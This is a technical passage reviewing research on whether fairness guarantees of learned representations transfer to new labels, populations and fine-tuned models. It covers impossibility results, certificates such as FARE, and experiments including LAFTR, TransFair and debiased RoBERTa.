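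In the lending example, let $f$ be having a steady job and $g$ be owning a home. A classifier that selects people with steady jobs satisfies equalized odds as a predictor of home ownership, since it selects half of the owners and half of the non-owners in each group. But a classifier that selects homeowners violates equalized odds as a predictor of having a steady job, since it selects 70% of the people with steady jobs in group A and only 30% in group B.

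The printed lemma behind this theorem omits the trivial exception where one label is the negation of the other. Suppose $f$ is repayment and $g$ is default. A classifier that outputs $g$ predicts repayment incorrectly for everyone. Both of its error rates are 1 in each group, so it satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates. A representation that contains only the repayment label allows four classifiers, which select everyone, nobody, the repayers or the defaulters. All four satisfy equalized odds on both labels. The exception matters little in practice because the two labels contain the same information.

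A more important limit is that the theorem concerns what a user could build. The paper distinguishes malicious users from those who only want accuracy. A user who only wants accuracy and reaches 100% will have no gap, because a head that predicts its own label perfectly always satisfies equalized odds on that label, as the home insurance head did. But real heads make mistakes, and these may fall mostly on one group.

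### Guarantees for unknown labels on a known population

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, present their work as a complement to these impossibility results. They assume that the population stays the same and ask what a designer can guarantee without knowing the target label. They compare the groups' representations using the *total variation distance*:

$$\alpha=\frac12\sum_z\big|P(z\mid A)-P(z\mid B)\big|$$

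The lending encoder has four possible outputs. Their shares are 0.35, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.15 in group A, and 0.15, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.35 in group B, so $\alpha$ is 0.4. This distance equals the success of the best possible adversary, so by the bound behind LAFTR no head can have a demographic parity gap larger than $\alpha$. The home insurance head has a gap of 0.4, the largest the bound allows.

A small $\alpha$ doesn't limit the equality of opportunity gap. If the encoder passes on only $u$, $\alpha$ is 0, but the classifier that selects on $u$ had a gap of 0.40 on course completion. Group can't be predicted from the representation in the population as a whole, but it can be among the people who would complete the course.

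Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli therefore add a condition on how well the representation predicts the target label. They define $\beta$ as 1 minus the total variation distance between the representations of people with positive and negative labels. When $\beta$ is 0, a head can predict the label perfectly. If $\alpha$ is also 0, the groups must have equal base rates and the same distribution of representations within each label, so every head satisfies all three criteria. When neither is 0, the gap on each criterion is at most a constant times the larger of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The constant depends on the base rates and group sizes. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, gives the exact worst case.

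With only $u$ in the representation, $\beta$ for course completion is 0.83, so the guarantee is very weak. The best head would have a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases) of only 58%. The paper argues that people are unlikely to deploy such inaccurate predictions. This is not fully reassuring, because a Florida county used COMPAS even though the error rates ProPublica reported for it imply a balanced accuracy of only about 64% in each group.

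Unequal base rates also prevent $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from both being zero. For the home insurance label, the paper's formula gives $\beta\ge 0.16-0.4\alpha$, which limits a representation that hides the group completely to 92% accuracy. The 80% limit given above is stricter, so the formula's bound can be far from the tightest possible.

The guarantees can be much weaker for equality of opportunity than for demographic parity. On UCI Adult, with groups defined by gender, the best encoder had a parity guarantee of 0.146 but an equality of opportunity guarantee of 1, which allows any level of unfairness. On pictures of objects with independent attributes, the equality of opportunity guarantees were between 0.11 and 0.34.

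The figure of 0.146 comes from one trained adversary, which guessed gender with a balanced accuracy of 57.3%, so even this figure is not a strict limit.

### FARE: certificates from a finite set of cells

*FARE* (Fairness with Restricted Encoders; Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by allowing the encoder only a limited number of outputs. A decision tree divides people into cells by their features, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. A later head can treat cells differently but cannot distinguish between people in the same cell.

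The tree chooses each split to minimise a weighted average of this quantity over the resulting cells:

$$(1-\gamma)\,2p_y(1-p_y)+\gamma\,\big[0.5-2p_A(1-p_A)\big]$$

Here, $p_y$ is the share of people in the cell with a positive source label, and $p_A$ is the share from group A. The first part is small when nearly everyone in the cell has the same label, and the second is zero when the cell contains equal numbers from each group. A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to fairness.

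In the lending example, the tree splits on $u$ first. Before weighting, a further split on $v$ would reduce the label part from 0.375 to 0.33 but raise the group part from 0 to 0.08. The second split lowers the total only if $\gamma$ is below 0.36. Above that value, the best tree has two cells and removes $v$ from the representation, which the penalised head does not do.

With a finite number of cells, the best adversary is easy to describe. In each cell, it guesses the group in which that cell is more common. Its balanced accuracy $S$ gives the same limit on the demographic parity gap:

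$$S=\frac12\sum_i\max\big(P(z_i\mid A),\,P(z_i\mid B)\big),\qquad \mathrm{gap}\le 2S-1$$

For the four combinations of $u$ and $v$, $S$ is 0.7 and the limit is 0.4, as before.

A developer has to estimate these shares from a sample, so FARE calculates an upper limit on $S$ in three steps. It first uses the training data to find a range for the size of each group. It then uses validation data, which was not used to build the tree, to calculate the most uneven plausible mix of groups in each cell. Finally, it averages over the cells on test data and adds a margin for sampling error. The steps have error probabilities of 0.5%, 4% and 0.5%, so the resulting *certificate* holds with 95% confidence.

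On health records with patients divided at age 60, one classifier had a measured parity gap of 0.262 and a certified limit of 0.391. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all stayed below the limit. A limit this high still allows a lot of unfairness, but it also applies to classifiers trained on the representation later.

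Using more cells generally makes the representation more accurate, but it loosens the certificate because each cell contains fewer people. On California census data with settings that favoured accuracy, raising the maximum number of cells from 3 to 50 increased accuracy from 78.6% to 81.2%. The measured gap fell from 0.081 to 0.058, while the certificate rose from 0.138 to 0.303. With settings that favoured fairness, the certificate rose less, from 0.028 to 0.082, but accuracy at 50 cells was only 77.7%.

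The parity certificate covers any target label on the same population. For equality of opportunity, FARE applies the same calculation only to people with a positive label. The designer therefore needs the target label in advance, and the limit covers only that label, as with LAFTR.

### Bounds for a new population

When the population changes, a classifier's demographic parity gap can grow by no more than the sum of the absolute changes in the two groups' selection rates. In the lender's new region, the selection rate rose by 0.10 in group A and fell by 0.10 in group B, so the gap could be at most 0.20, and it reached that limit.

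Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*, prove a bound of this kind for error rates. Their version of equality of opportunity compares false positive rates, so it concerns people whose true label is negative. For every classifier of a given type, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\mathrm{gap}_T\le\mathrm{gap}_S+\tfrac12 d_A+\tfrac12 d_B+8\sqrt{\frac{2D\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}+e_A+e_B$$

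The subscripts $S$ and $T$ stand for source and target. The distance $d_A$ measures how easily classifiers of that type can tell source negatives from target negatives in group A, and $d_B$ does the same for group B. The square-root term accounts for sampling error, where $m$ is the number of people in each sample and $D$ measures how flexible the classifiers are. $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the combined source and target errors of the best single classifier for both tasks. They can be zero for false positives, because a classifier that rejects everyone never makes a false positive. The bound for equalized odds has four distances, one for each combination of group and label, and requires a classifier that predicts well in all four.

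Standard theory for transferring models compares the source and target populations as a whole, so a change within a small group has little effect on the comparison. Schumann and colleagues' bound gives both groups equal weight. They illustrate the danger with artificial data in which the minority is 10% of the source population. In the target, the majority stays the same, but the minority's positive and negative cases swap places. A linear classifier trained on the source then has a false positive rate close to 0% for the majority and close to 100% for the minority.

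A new label can have the same effect as a new population, because it changes who counts as qualified. With repayment as the label, the lender's classifier selected 72% of qualified people in group A and 78% in group B, but with course completion as the label, it selected 80% and 40%. Adding the change in each group's rate to the original gap gives an upper limit of $0.06+0.08+0.38=0.52$ for the new gap, which was actually 0.40.

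The bound is more useful for understanding than for certification. For a linear classifier with two features, samples of 1,000 and 95% confidence, the sampling term alone is about 1.8, although no gap can exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 560,000 people in each sample. Measuring the distances also requires true labels and group labels from the target population, which a developer could use to measure the classifier's gap directly. But the bound applies to every classifier of the chosen type at once, so it can guide training. It implies that training should bring source and target data closer together within each group.

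### Why the positive and negative results are compatible

The results differ mainly in whether the designer chooses the encoder before or after learning about the population. Every useful encoder fails on at least one population, but a designer who can sample a particular population can build and test an encoder for it.

| Result | Population | Target label | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossibility for demographic parity | Any | Not used | The gap can reach 1 |
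| Impossibility for equalized odds | One, fixed | Two, both perfectly predictable | No guarantee if either has unequal base rates |
| Total variation limit | One, known | Any for parity, but well predicted for error rates | Upper limit on every head's gap |
| FARE certificate | One, sampled | Any for parity, but specified for error rates | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
| Source-to-target bound | Two, both sampled | Needed in both samples | Target gap limited by source gap and distances |

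Jovanović and colleagues call their certificate "distribution-free" because their method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It still requires the sample to come from the population on which people will use the heads, so it is consistent with the impossibility result. Suppose the lender builds a two-cell tree from $u$ and gets a certificate close to zero. That certificate is correct for the original population but does not apply in the new region, where the groups' shares of steady jobs differ by 0.20 and a valid certificate would have to be at least 0.20. The team's test on census data from the year after training also gave somewhat worse results.

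The bound of Schumann and colleagues is also informative only when the developer knows that the source and target populations are similar. Half of each distance can be as large as 1, so for an arbitrary target population the bound allows a gap of any size.

The results for equalized odds agree. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli can guarantee a gap of zero only when the label is perfectly predictable and the representation hides the group completely. Both conditions can hold only when base rates are equal, a case the impossibility theorem does not rule out. When base rates are unequal, the designer can still get approximate guarantees, or specify the label in advance as FARE does. Oneto and Chiappa argue that fairness generalises across tasks only if the method learns from several tasks.

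*Impossibility results for fair representations* explains its conflict with earlier positive papers in much the same way. In those papers, the designers of the representations had access to the distribution used to evaluate fairness, which it considers realistic only in very limited situations. One of its illustrations is misleading, however. The illustration contrasts a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other with a bank branch that has 80 and 37 applicants. Changing the relative size of the groups doesn't affect any of the three gaps, because each rate is calculated within a group. The branch has a problem only if its applicants from at least one group differ from the people in that group in the training set.

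## Tests that keep the encoder and fit a new classifier

A theoretical bound limits how unfair a later head could be, but most people who fit a new head only want accurate predictions. Experiments can measure the gap they end up with. Madras and colleagues set out the usual procedure in 2018:

1. Train an encoder on the source task with a fairness constraint.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the original head.
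3. Fit an ordinary head to the target label, with no fairness term, using people the encoder has not seen.
4. Measure the new head's accuracy and gap on further unseen people.

Some researchers compare this gap with that of a head on an unconstrained encoder, and others with that of a classifier trained for the target label on the raw data. The raw-data comparison can mislead because reusing an encoder can change the gap by itself. For one label in the 2018 experiment, the equalized odds gap was 0.324 for the raw-data classifier, 0.155 for a head on the constrained encoder, and 0.125 for a head on the unconstrained encoder. The gap was smaller with the unconstrained encoder than with the constrained one, even though the raw-data comparison makes the constraint appear to have halved it.

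### A new head for the same label

The mildest test keeps the same population and label. Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Bias Mitigation in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Enhanced Fairness and Efficiency*, trained a small network on 60% of UCI Adult to predict incomes above $50,000, with a penalty for violating either equalized odds or demographic parity between men and women. They then froze everything except the final layer and refitted that layer without the penalty on data from the other 40%. The paper calls this 40% a "new task", but the experiment shows only what happens when a developer drops the penalty while predicting the same label.

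| Penalty | Weight | Gap before refitting | Gap after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 0.1 | 0.068 | 0.206 | 16.8% | 16.7% |
| | 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.183 | 17.5% | 17.2% |
| | 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.186 | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Demographic parity | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 17.5% |
| | 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.173 | 17.5% | 17.8% |
| | 0.9 | 0.031 | 0.172 | 20.2% | 17.1% |

Each row shows the gap that its penalty targeted. The equalized odds gap is the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and the error is 100% minus the F1 score.

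With the strongest penalty, the equalized odds gap rose from 0.008 to 0.186 and the parity gap from 0.031 to 0.172. When the label stays the same, the share of the original improvement that survives is:

$$\text{share kept}=\frac{\mathrm{gap}_{\text{no penalty}}-\mathrm{gap}_{\text{new head}}}{\mathrm{gap}_{\text{no penalty}}-\mathrm{gap}_{\text{old head}}}$$

A model trained without a penalty had gaps of 0.223 and 0.192, so the shares kept were about 17% and 12%. These shares are rough because the unpenalised model's gaps were measured before refitting.

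After refitting, the strength of the penalty made almost no difference. The parity gap was between 0.171 and 0.173 for all three weights, and the model regained most of the accuracy it had lost under the strongest penalties. One would expect this if the penalty had mainly changed the head. A plot of the representations also supports this explanation, because the men and women whom the model predicted to have high incomes still formed two visible clusters. Zhang and Zhou call the effect of refitting unpredictable, but it was fairly regular on this dataset.

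They also applied the penalty during the second stage, starting from the unpenalised model. The table includes their own method, *weight importance neutralization*, which doesn't use a penalty.

| Second stage | Error | Equalized odds gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpenalised model) | 16.2% | 0.223 | 0.192 |
| Equalized odds penalty, weight 0.5 | 17.4% | 0.150 | 0.183 |
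| Equalized odds penalty, weight 0.9 | 18.8% | 0.147 | 0.184 |
| Demographic parity penalty, weight 0.5 | 17.7% | 0.201 | 0.168 |
| Demographic parity penalty, weight 0.9 | 18.5% | 0.204 | 0.143 |
| Weight importance neutralization | 15.8% | 0.197 | 0.180 |

Reapplying the penalty helped, but mostly on the criterion it targeted, and the remaining gaps were much larger than those the same penalties had achieved in the first stage. These figures depend on the penalty weights the team tried, since a penalised classifier can in principle reach a parity gap of zero, if only by giving everyone the same answer.

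Neutralization first measures how strongly each weight affects the predictions (its *Fisher information*), separately for men and women, and averages the two values. It then replaces the final layer with two smaller layers that best preserve the weights with high averages, and refits these layers on the new data. The method requires group labels for the new data but doesn't require choosing a fairness criterion.

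Neutralization was the most accurate option, and it reduced the number of trainable parameters from 742 to 46. It had little effect on fairness, lowering the parity gap by 0.012, about half the standard deviation across ten runs. Pre-training with a strong penalty and then refitting the last layer with no precautions gave slightly smaller gaps (0.186 and 0.172) but more errors. On two sets of face photographs, neutralization had a clearer advantage over ordinary refitting.

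Fairness can carry over to a new classifier much better if the penalty acts on the representation. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) penalises the *distance covariance* between representation and group among people with the same label. For two groups, this quantity is larger when representations differ more between groups than within them, and it is zero only if both groups' representations have the same distribution. Most of the larger improvements in fairness remained after a new classifier was fitted for the same label.

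| Data and groups | Measure | No penalty | Original head | Fresh head | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad tweets, dialect | True positive rates | 39.0 | 10.5 | 10.9 | 98% |
| 28 occupations, gender | True positive rates | 15.6 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 92% |
| Wavy hair in photographs, gender | True positive rates | 29.1 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 92% |
| UCI Adult, gender | Score distributions | 12.5 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 96% |
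| Bank customers, age | True positive rates | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.7 | None |

The true positive rate measure averages over all labels, so for a yes-or-no label it also covers false positives. The score measure is the largest parity gap that any threshold could produce. Both are in percentage points. The Bank result shows that a new classifier can erase a small improvement. On the occupations, the score measure was also slightly higher with the penalty than without it (6.8 against 6.7), even though the true positive rates stayed closer together.

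UCI Adult appears in both studies, and the contrast there is large, with 96% of the improvement kept in one and 12% in the other. The networks and measures differ, so the penalty's position may not explain all of it. But *Deep Fair Learning* also proves why its approach should help. If $p$ and $q$ are the two groups' shares of the population and $D$ is the squared distance covariance between representation and group, the difference in mean scores for a new head $h$ satisfies:

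$$\big|E[h\mid A]-E[h\mid B]\big|\le\frac{M}{2pq}\sqrt{D}$$

$M$ limits how sharply the head can react to small differences in the representation. A more flexible head has a larger $M$ and therefore a weaker guarantee. The experiments used the version that compares people with the same label, and its guarantee covers error rates on that label only. A head for another label would need a separate test.

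### Ten new labels for the same patients

Madras and colleagues ran such a test in 2018 on the Heritage Health data, which contain insurance claims and medical records for more than 60,000 patients. The source label was whether a patient's Charlson index, an estimate of the risk of dying in the next few years, was above zero. The groups were again split at age 70. The target labels recorded whether a patient had filed a claim for each of the ten most common groups of medical conditions. The share of patients with a claim ranged from 9% to 60%, depending on the conditions. The researchers fitted and tested the new heads on data from about 20,000 patients that had not been used to train the encoder.

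In this experiment, Madras and colleagues trained the LAFTR encoder so that a decoder could rebuild the patient's record, and they set the weight on predicting the source label to zero. They found this worked better. The equalized odds adversary still received the source label, but the other adversaries gave similar results.

"Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations" compares LAFTR with a classifier trained on the raw data and with three other encoders. Those three were trained to predict the Charlson label, one without a fairness constraint, one with an ordinary fairness penalty, and one against an adversary that received only the output. The table lists each target label by its code in the dataset and gives the sum of its two equalized odds gaps.

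| Target label | Unconstrained encoder | LAFTR | Penalty | Output adversary | Raw data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSC2A3 | 0.370 | 0.281 | 0.381 | 0.378 | 0.362 |
| METAB3 | 0.579 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.510 |
| ARTHSPIN | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.373 | 0.337 | 0.280 |
| NEUMENT | 0.419 | 0.199 | 0.332 | 0.450 | 0.419 |
| RESPR4 | 0.160 | 0.051 | 0.223 | 0.091 | 0.181 |
| MISCHRT | 0.213 | 0.095 | 0.171 | 0.206 | 0.217 |
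| SKNAUT | 0.125 | 0.155 | 0.205 | 0.315 | 0.324 |
| GIBLEED | 0.176 | 0.110 | 0.141 | 0.187 | 0.189 |
| INFEC4 | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.026 | 0.012 | 0.106 |
| TRAUMA | 0.028 | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| Average | 0.244 | 0.158 | 0.232 | 0.249 | 0.261 |

LAFTR had the smallest gap on seven of the ten labels. Compared with the unconstrained encoder, it reduced the gap on eight labels and by 35% on average. The ordinary penalty reduced the gap on five labels and increased it on the other five, which is no better than chance. The output adversary reduced it on four. Accuracy varied much less than fairness, and LAFTR's was only marginally lower than that of the other models. (The paper puts LAFTR's average improvement over the raw-data classifier at about 20%, but the figures in its table work out at about 41%.)

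Madras and colleagues concluded that their representations stay useful and still improve fairness on new tasks. In the talk *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferrable Representations* (2018), Madras, Creager and colleagues repeated that conclusion but listed the limits of the approach, the choice of datasets and better methods as open questions. Their larger hope was that a data owner who could guarantee fair predictors would no longer need to impose fairness rules on the companies that buy the data. The results fall well short of that hope, since on METAB3 the rates of the two age groups still differed by a combined 44 percentage points.

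The comparison also lacks a third encoder, trained to rebuild the input without an adversary. LAFTR differed from the unconstrained encoder both in having an adversary and in learning to rebuild the input rather than predict the Charlson label. The third encoder would have shown how much each change contributed.

### Labels ranked by their similarity to the source

Ten labels are enough to show that the results vary, but Madras and colleagues did not measure how closely each label was related to the source label. Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, built a benchmark called TransFair to do this. They point out that most papers test a representation only on the label used to train it, so the encoder doesn't need to keep any other information. At the extreme, a representation could be a single bit containing the predicted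 source label. It would do as well as any other representation on that test but be almost useless for predicting other labels.

TransFair contains two datasets, each with one source label and four target labels. The census data cover 183,896 working people in California in 2014, with men and women as the groups. The health data are 218,415 records from Heritage Health, with the age threshold at 60 instead of 70. The team kept only target labels for which an ordinary classifier had a parity gap between 0.05 and 0.5 and was clearly more accurate than always guessing the more common answer. They ranked the labels by *agreement*, the share of people whose source and target labels match.

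| Label | Agreement with source | Parity gap, raw-data classifier | Accuracy, raw-data classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Census:** income above $50,000 (source) | 100% | 0.065 | 80.0% |
| Earnings above $70,000 | 86.3% | 0.066 | 84.2% |
| Income above $30,000 | 81.0% | 0.055 | 80.1% |
| Commute of more than 20 minutes | 59.3% | 0.066 | 72.7% |
| Worked at least 50 weeks in the year | 54.5% | 0.054 | 82.1% |
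| **Health:** Charlson index above zero (source) | 100% | 0.358 | 75.1% |
| METAB3 | 70.3% | 0.394 | 78.4% |
| NEUMENT | 63.3% | 0.242 | 81.4% |
| ARTHSPIN | 61.9% | 0.174 | 79.4% |
| MSC2a3 | 50.0% | 0.201 | 78.4% |

Pouget and colleagues treat 50% agreement as a sign that two labels are independent. Independent labels agree exactly half the time only if at least one of them splits the population in half. About 36% of the census sample earned over $50,000, and 73% probably worked at least 50 weeks. If those labels were independent, they would agree for only about 43% of people, so the weeks-worked label is more closely related to income than its agreement score suggests.

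The team tested five ways of training an encoder, including normalizing flows and FARE's decision trees. Each method used only the source label to determine what information to keep. The team ran every method with many settings, trained a small neural network on each representation to predict each label, and compared accuracy with the demographic parity gap. To allow for variation, they trained each network five times and recorded the average accuracy and the largest gap.

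All five methods did reasonably well on the labels closest to the source, such as earnings above $70,000 and METAB3, but much worse on weakly related labels. In the health data, some of the representations meant to be fair led to larger parity gaps than the raw data did. The ranking of methods also changed. FARE was the best overall on the source labels, but sIPM-LFR matched or slightly beat it on others, such as commuting time. A developer who chose a method by its results on the source label could therefore have picked one that did worse than another on the new label.

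Hiding group information can widen a gap, for example when the encoder discards a harmless feature that the new label needs. In the lending example, a raw-data classifier that approves everyone whose chance of repaying is above 0.5 selects exactly the people with steady jobs. Steady jobs are equally common in both groups, so the classifier's parity gap is zero. Suppose an encoder trained for home insurance under a weak constraint has kept home ownership and dropped steady jobs. The chance of repaying is then 0.65 for homeowners and 0.35 for everyone else, so the best head approves all homeowners and no one else, which gives a parity gap of 0.40.

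This doesn't contradict FARE's certificates, because a certified limit can be higher than the gap the raw data would produce for a particular label. For example, the earlier limit of 0.391 on the health data is close to the raw-data gap for the Charlson label but almost twice the gap for MSC2a3. A head for MSC2a3 could therefore be less fair than a raw-data classifier without violating the certificate.

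TransFair compares each representation with a classifier trained on raw data, not with an unconstrained encoder trained on the same source label, so it can't fully separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of reusing an encoder. It covers only two datasets, one criterion and one type of head. The health data are the stronger test because the gaps in the census data were small to begin with.

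### Keeping more information, or using the target label

Pouget and colleagues then changed what the encoder had to preserve. A *reconstruction loss* rewards a representation from which one can recover the original features, whatever the label. For FARE, they replaced the source-label term with the average squared distance between each person's features $x_i$ and the mean $\bar x_j$ of the cell $j$ containing that person:

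$$\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i\in j}\lVert x_i-\bar x_j\rVert^2$$

The tree then groups people by overall similarity rather than by similarities that predict the source label. This greatly improved FARE's results on the weakly related labels but made them worse on the closely related ones. The other two methods tested this way improved only slightly, and only on certain labels, such as weeks worked. Their representations were still not useful on MSC2a3.

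Adding reconstruction can also mean losing FARE's guarantees. Preserving more detail takes more cells, and the experiments used up to 12,800, compared with at most 200 for the original version. Above 200 cells, a certificate generally can't be calculated. A developer using this method may therefore have to choose between a representation that serves more labels and one with a proven limit on unfairness.

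As a control, the team trained FARE directly on each target label, and it reached a reasonable balance of accuracy and fairness every time. The difficult labels were therefore not simply hard to predict fairly. The advantage of training on the target label instead of the source label generally grew as the two labels became less similar. The difficulty therefore came from the mismatch between labels, at least for FARE.

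The four health labels in TransFair are also among the ten in the LAFTR experiment. Compared with the unconstrained encoder, LAFTR reduced the equalized odds gap by 24% on both METAB3 and MSC2A3, although TransFair puts these two labels at opposite ends of its ranking. The reductions were larger on ARTHSPIN (42%) and NEUMENT (53%). The two studies used different fairness criteria and age thresholds, so the comparison is only suggestive. But LAFTR's encoder learned to rebuild the input rather than to predict the source label, which may be why its results did not follow TransFair's ranking.

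### Newer encoders

*FairSplit* (October 2026) provides the clearest recent case of fairness carrying over to a different label. It trained a small network on frozen features from three large image encoders to predict high cheekbones in CelebA, with men and women as the groups. It then froze that network too and fitted a linear head to predict whether a person was young, without using the group labels. Its heads use only the part of the representation meant to be fair. The comparison model went through the same steps without the fairness terms, so any difference comes from the constraint.

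| Image encoder | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 21.4 → 9.1 | 23.6 → 4.8 | 96.5 → 93.1 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 23.4 → 12.2 | 29.4 → 8.5 | 96.6 → 93.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 23.5 → 9.1 | 35.3 → 7.1 | 95.2 → 90.9 |

The parity gap fell by roughly half or more with every encoder, and the equalized odds gap by at least 70%. On DINOv2, the parity gap fell more for the new label (61%) than for the cheekbones label the network had learned (47%). The team chose its settings on the first encoder and reused them on the others, so the results are less likely to be due to lucky tuning.

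The experiment tested only one pair of labels, though, and both describe the same set of faces. It also tested only linear heads. A small neural network could still recover a person's sex from the part of the cheekbones representation meant for prediction, with 97% balanced accuracy on CLIP ViT-L/14, and a non-linear head for the new label could use that information. On source labels, the parity gap still fell with non-linear heads, but by less than with linear ones. For attractiveness in CelebA, it fell from 53.7 to 23.1 points with a non-linear head and from 52.8 to 18.3 with a linear one.

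*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (August 2026) found a similar dependence on the classifier. The paper compared its pre-trained model's representations with those of two older methods that have to be fitted to each dataset. The task was predicting income in Alabama, with groups defined in turn by gender, race and age. Logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees all achieved a competitive balance of accuracy and fairness on the pre-trained model's representations, although the encoder had not been fitted to this task. One of the older methods, which removes only linear correlation with the group, worked best with logistic regression, the only linear classifier of the three.

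## Tests that fine-tune or prompt a pre-trained model

Fine-tuning keeps changing the encoder after the developer drops the fairness constraint, so it could completely undo the constraint's effect. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) provided the strongest evidence that part of the effect can survive. They debiased a language model on one dataset, fine-tuned it on another without a constraint, and usually found less bias than when they skipped the debiasing.

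### Debiasing RoBERTa before fine-tuning it

Jin and colleagues first fine-tuned RoBERTa, which has about 125 million parameters, on a source dataset with a debiasing term in the loss. They then replaced the head and fine-tuned the whole model on a target dataset without that term. The first stage is in-processing, so the experiment directly tests whether a training constraint carries over.

For hate speech, the debiasing term was a penalty on particular words. Classifiers often flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim" because their training data link the names of groups with hate. The importance $\phi(w,x)$ of a word $w$ in a sentence $x$ is the amount by which the prediction changes without that word, and the objective is:

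$$\min_f\;L(f)+\alpha\sum_{w\in W\cap x}\phi(w,x)^2$$

This penalty limits how much the model relies on the 25 group names in the list $W$. It doesn't compute a gap, so it needs a word list instead of a group label for each person. The penalty did not work for gender bias, for which the team used an adversary that tried to predict gender from the representation.

The table compares four ways of training a model for each target dataset. "Untreated" means fine-tuning RoBERTa directly on the target data. "Plain transfer" uses both training stages without debiasing, and "debiased transfer" adds the penalty or adversary in the first stage only. "Direct treatment" applies the penalty or adversary on the target data. The Gab posts come from a social network and the Stormfront posts from a white supremacist forum. Lower figures are better, and each ± is a standard deviation across runs.

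| Source → target | Measure | Untreated | Plain transfer | Debiased transfer | Direct treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gab → other half | Template disparity | 21.5 ± 2.8 | 17.7 ± 2.1 | 10.0 ± 1.1 | 4.8 ± 1.1 |
| Stormfront → Gab | Template disparity | 20.0 ± 5.7 | 14.0 ± 0.8 | 12.2 ± 3.3 | 4.2 ± 1.6 |
| Gab → Stormfront | Template disparity | 11.5 ± 5.1 | 8.3 ± 2.5 | 6.9 ± 1.1 | 3.8 ± 0.4 |
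| Toxic tweets → other toxic tweets | False positives, % | 21.2 ± 0.3 | 21.0 ± 1.1 | 18.8 ± 0.2 | 22.5 ± 0.9 |
| Occupations → coreference | F1 difference | 8.0 ± 0.5 | 10.5 ± 0.7 | 9.3 ± 1.4 | – |

The template disparity comes from 77,000 artificial sentences that mention different groups. It sums the differences between the false positive rate for sentences with each group name and the overall rate, so it isn't comparable with the two-group gaps in earlier experiments. The false positives are tweets in African American English that the model wrongly flags. Coreference means working out who a pronoun refers to, and the last row compares accuracy on sentences that fit gender stereotypes about jobs with accuracy on sentences that contradict them. The last two rows use the adversary.

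### How much of the improvement comes from the constraint

Debiased transfer from Stormfront to Gab reduced the disparity from 20.0 to 12.2. But transfer without debiasing reduced it to 14.0, so the debiasing penalty accounts for only 1.8 of the 7.8 points. Across six runs, that difference has a standard error of about 1.4, so chance could easily explain it. The coreference result is just as uncertain, with a difference of 1.3 and a standard error of about 0.9 across three runs. Both transferred models did worse than RoBERTa fine-tuned directly on coreference, because starting from occupation prediction increased the bias and the debiasing only partly offset the increase.

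*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) notes that several studies of debiasing by fine-tuning lack a control equivalent to plain transfer. They compare the debiased model only with the original pre-trained one, so they can't separate the effect of debiasing from that of fine-tuning itself. On Gab, leaving out that control would have made the penalty look more than four times as effective.

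Other results are clearer. On the second set of tweets, the adversary lowered false positives by 2.3 percentage points compared with plain transfer, with a standard error of about 0.6. Debiasing directly on this target dataset failed, so debiasing on the source worked better. The team also tested the hate speech models on harmless *New York Times* sentences that mention the same groups. For the models fine-tuned on Stormfront, debiasing on Gab reduced false positives from 23.0% to 18.8%, again with a standard error of about 0.6. Neither measure compares groups with each other, so a model that flagged less text of every kind would also improve on both.

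More of the debiasing effect carried over when the source and target data were similar. Between two halves of the Gab data, debiased transfer closed about 60% of the gap between plain transfer and debiasing directly on the target. It closed 31% from Gab to Stormfront and 18% from Stormfront to Gab. But even when the team split the first collection of tweets in half, debiasing on one half brought no clear benefit on the other.

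Debiased transfer did have an advantage in accuracy, with an F1 score on Gab of 49.9, against 49.6 for the untreated model and 43.4 with direct treatment. A cruder remedy, which needs no source dataset, is to set the stored representations of the 25 group names to zero before fine-tuning on Gab. This reduced the disparity to 12.0, but the F1 score was only 43.8.

Treating several biases in one source model was less reliable. Training on Gab and the tweets together, with a penalty for each, reduced the disparity on Stormfront from 11.0 to 8.4. Training on Stormfront and the tweets barely changed the disparity on Gab, which was 12.3 compared with 12.4 for plain transfer. Replacing the tweet penalty with an adversary raised it to 21.3. With three biases at once, one combination of methods produced unusable coreference models in five of six runs.

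*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* says that mitigating bias in the original model is known to reduce bias transfer, and cites this paper as evidence. The results support a weaker claim, because debiasing usually helped, but often by less than the variation between runs, and on hate speech it helped far less than direct treatment.

### Freezing the encoder, and the gradient explanation

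If fine-tuning erodes the debiasing, freezing the encoder should preserve it better. Jin and colleagues tried this, and also tried penalizing the encoder's weights for moving away from their debiased starting values.

| Second stage | Stormfront → Gab: disparity (F1) | Gab → Stormfront: disparity (F1) | Tweets: false positives (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 12.2 (49.9) | 6.9 (56.4) | 18.8% (91.2%) |
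| Penalty on weight changes | 14.2 (49.3) | 6.7 (55.8) | 20.1% (91.4%) |
| Frozen encoder | 7.8 (45.4) | 8.2 (47.3) | 35.2% (83.3%) |

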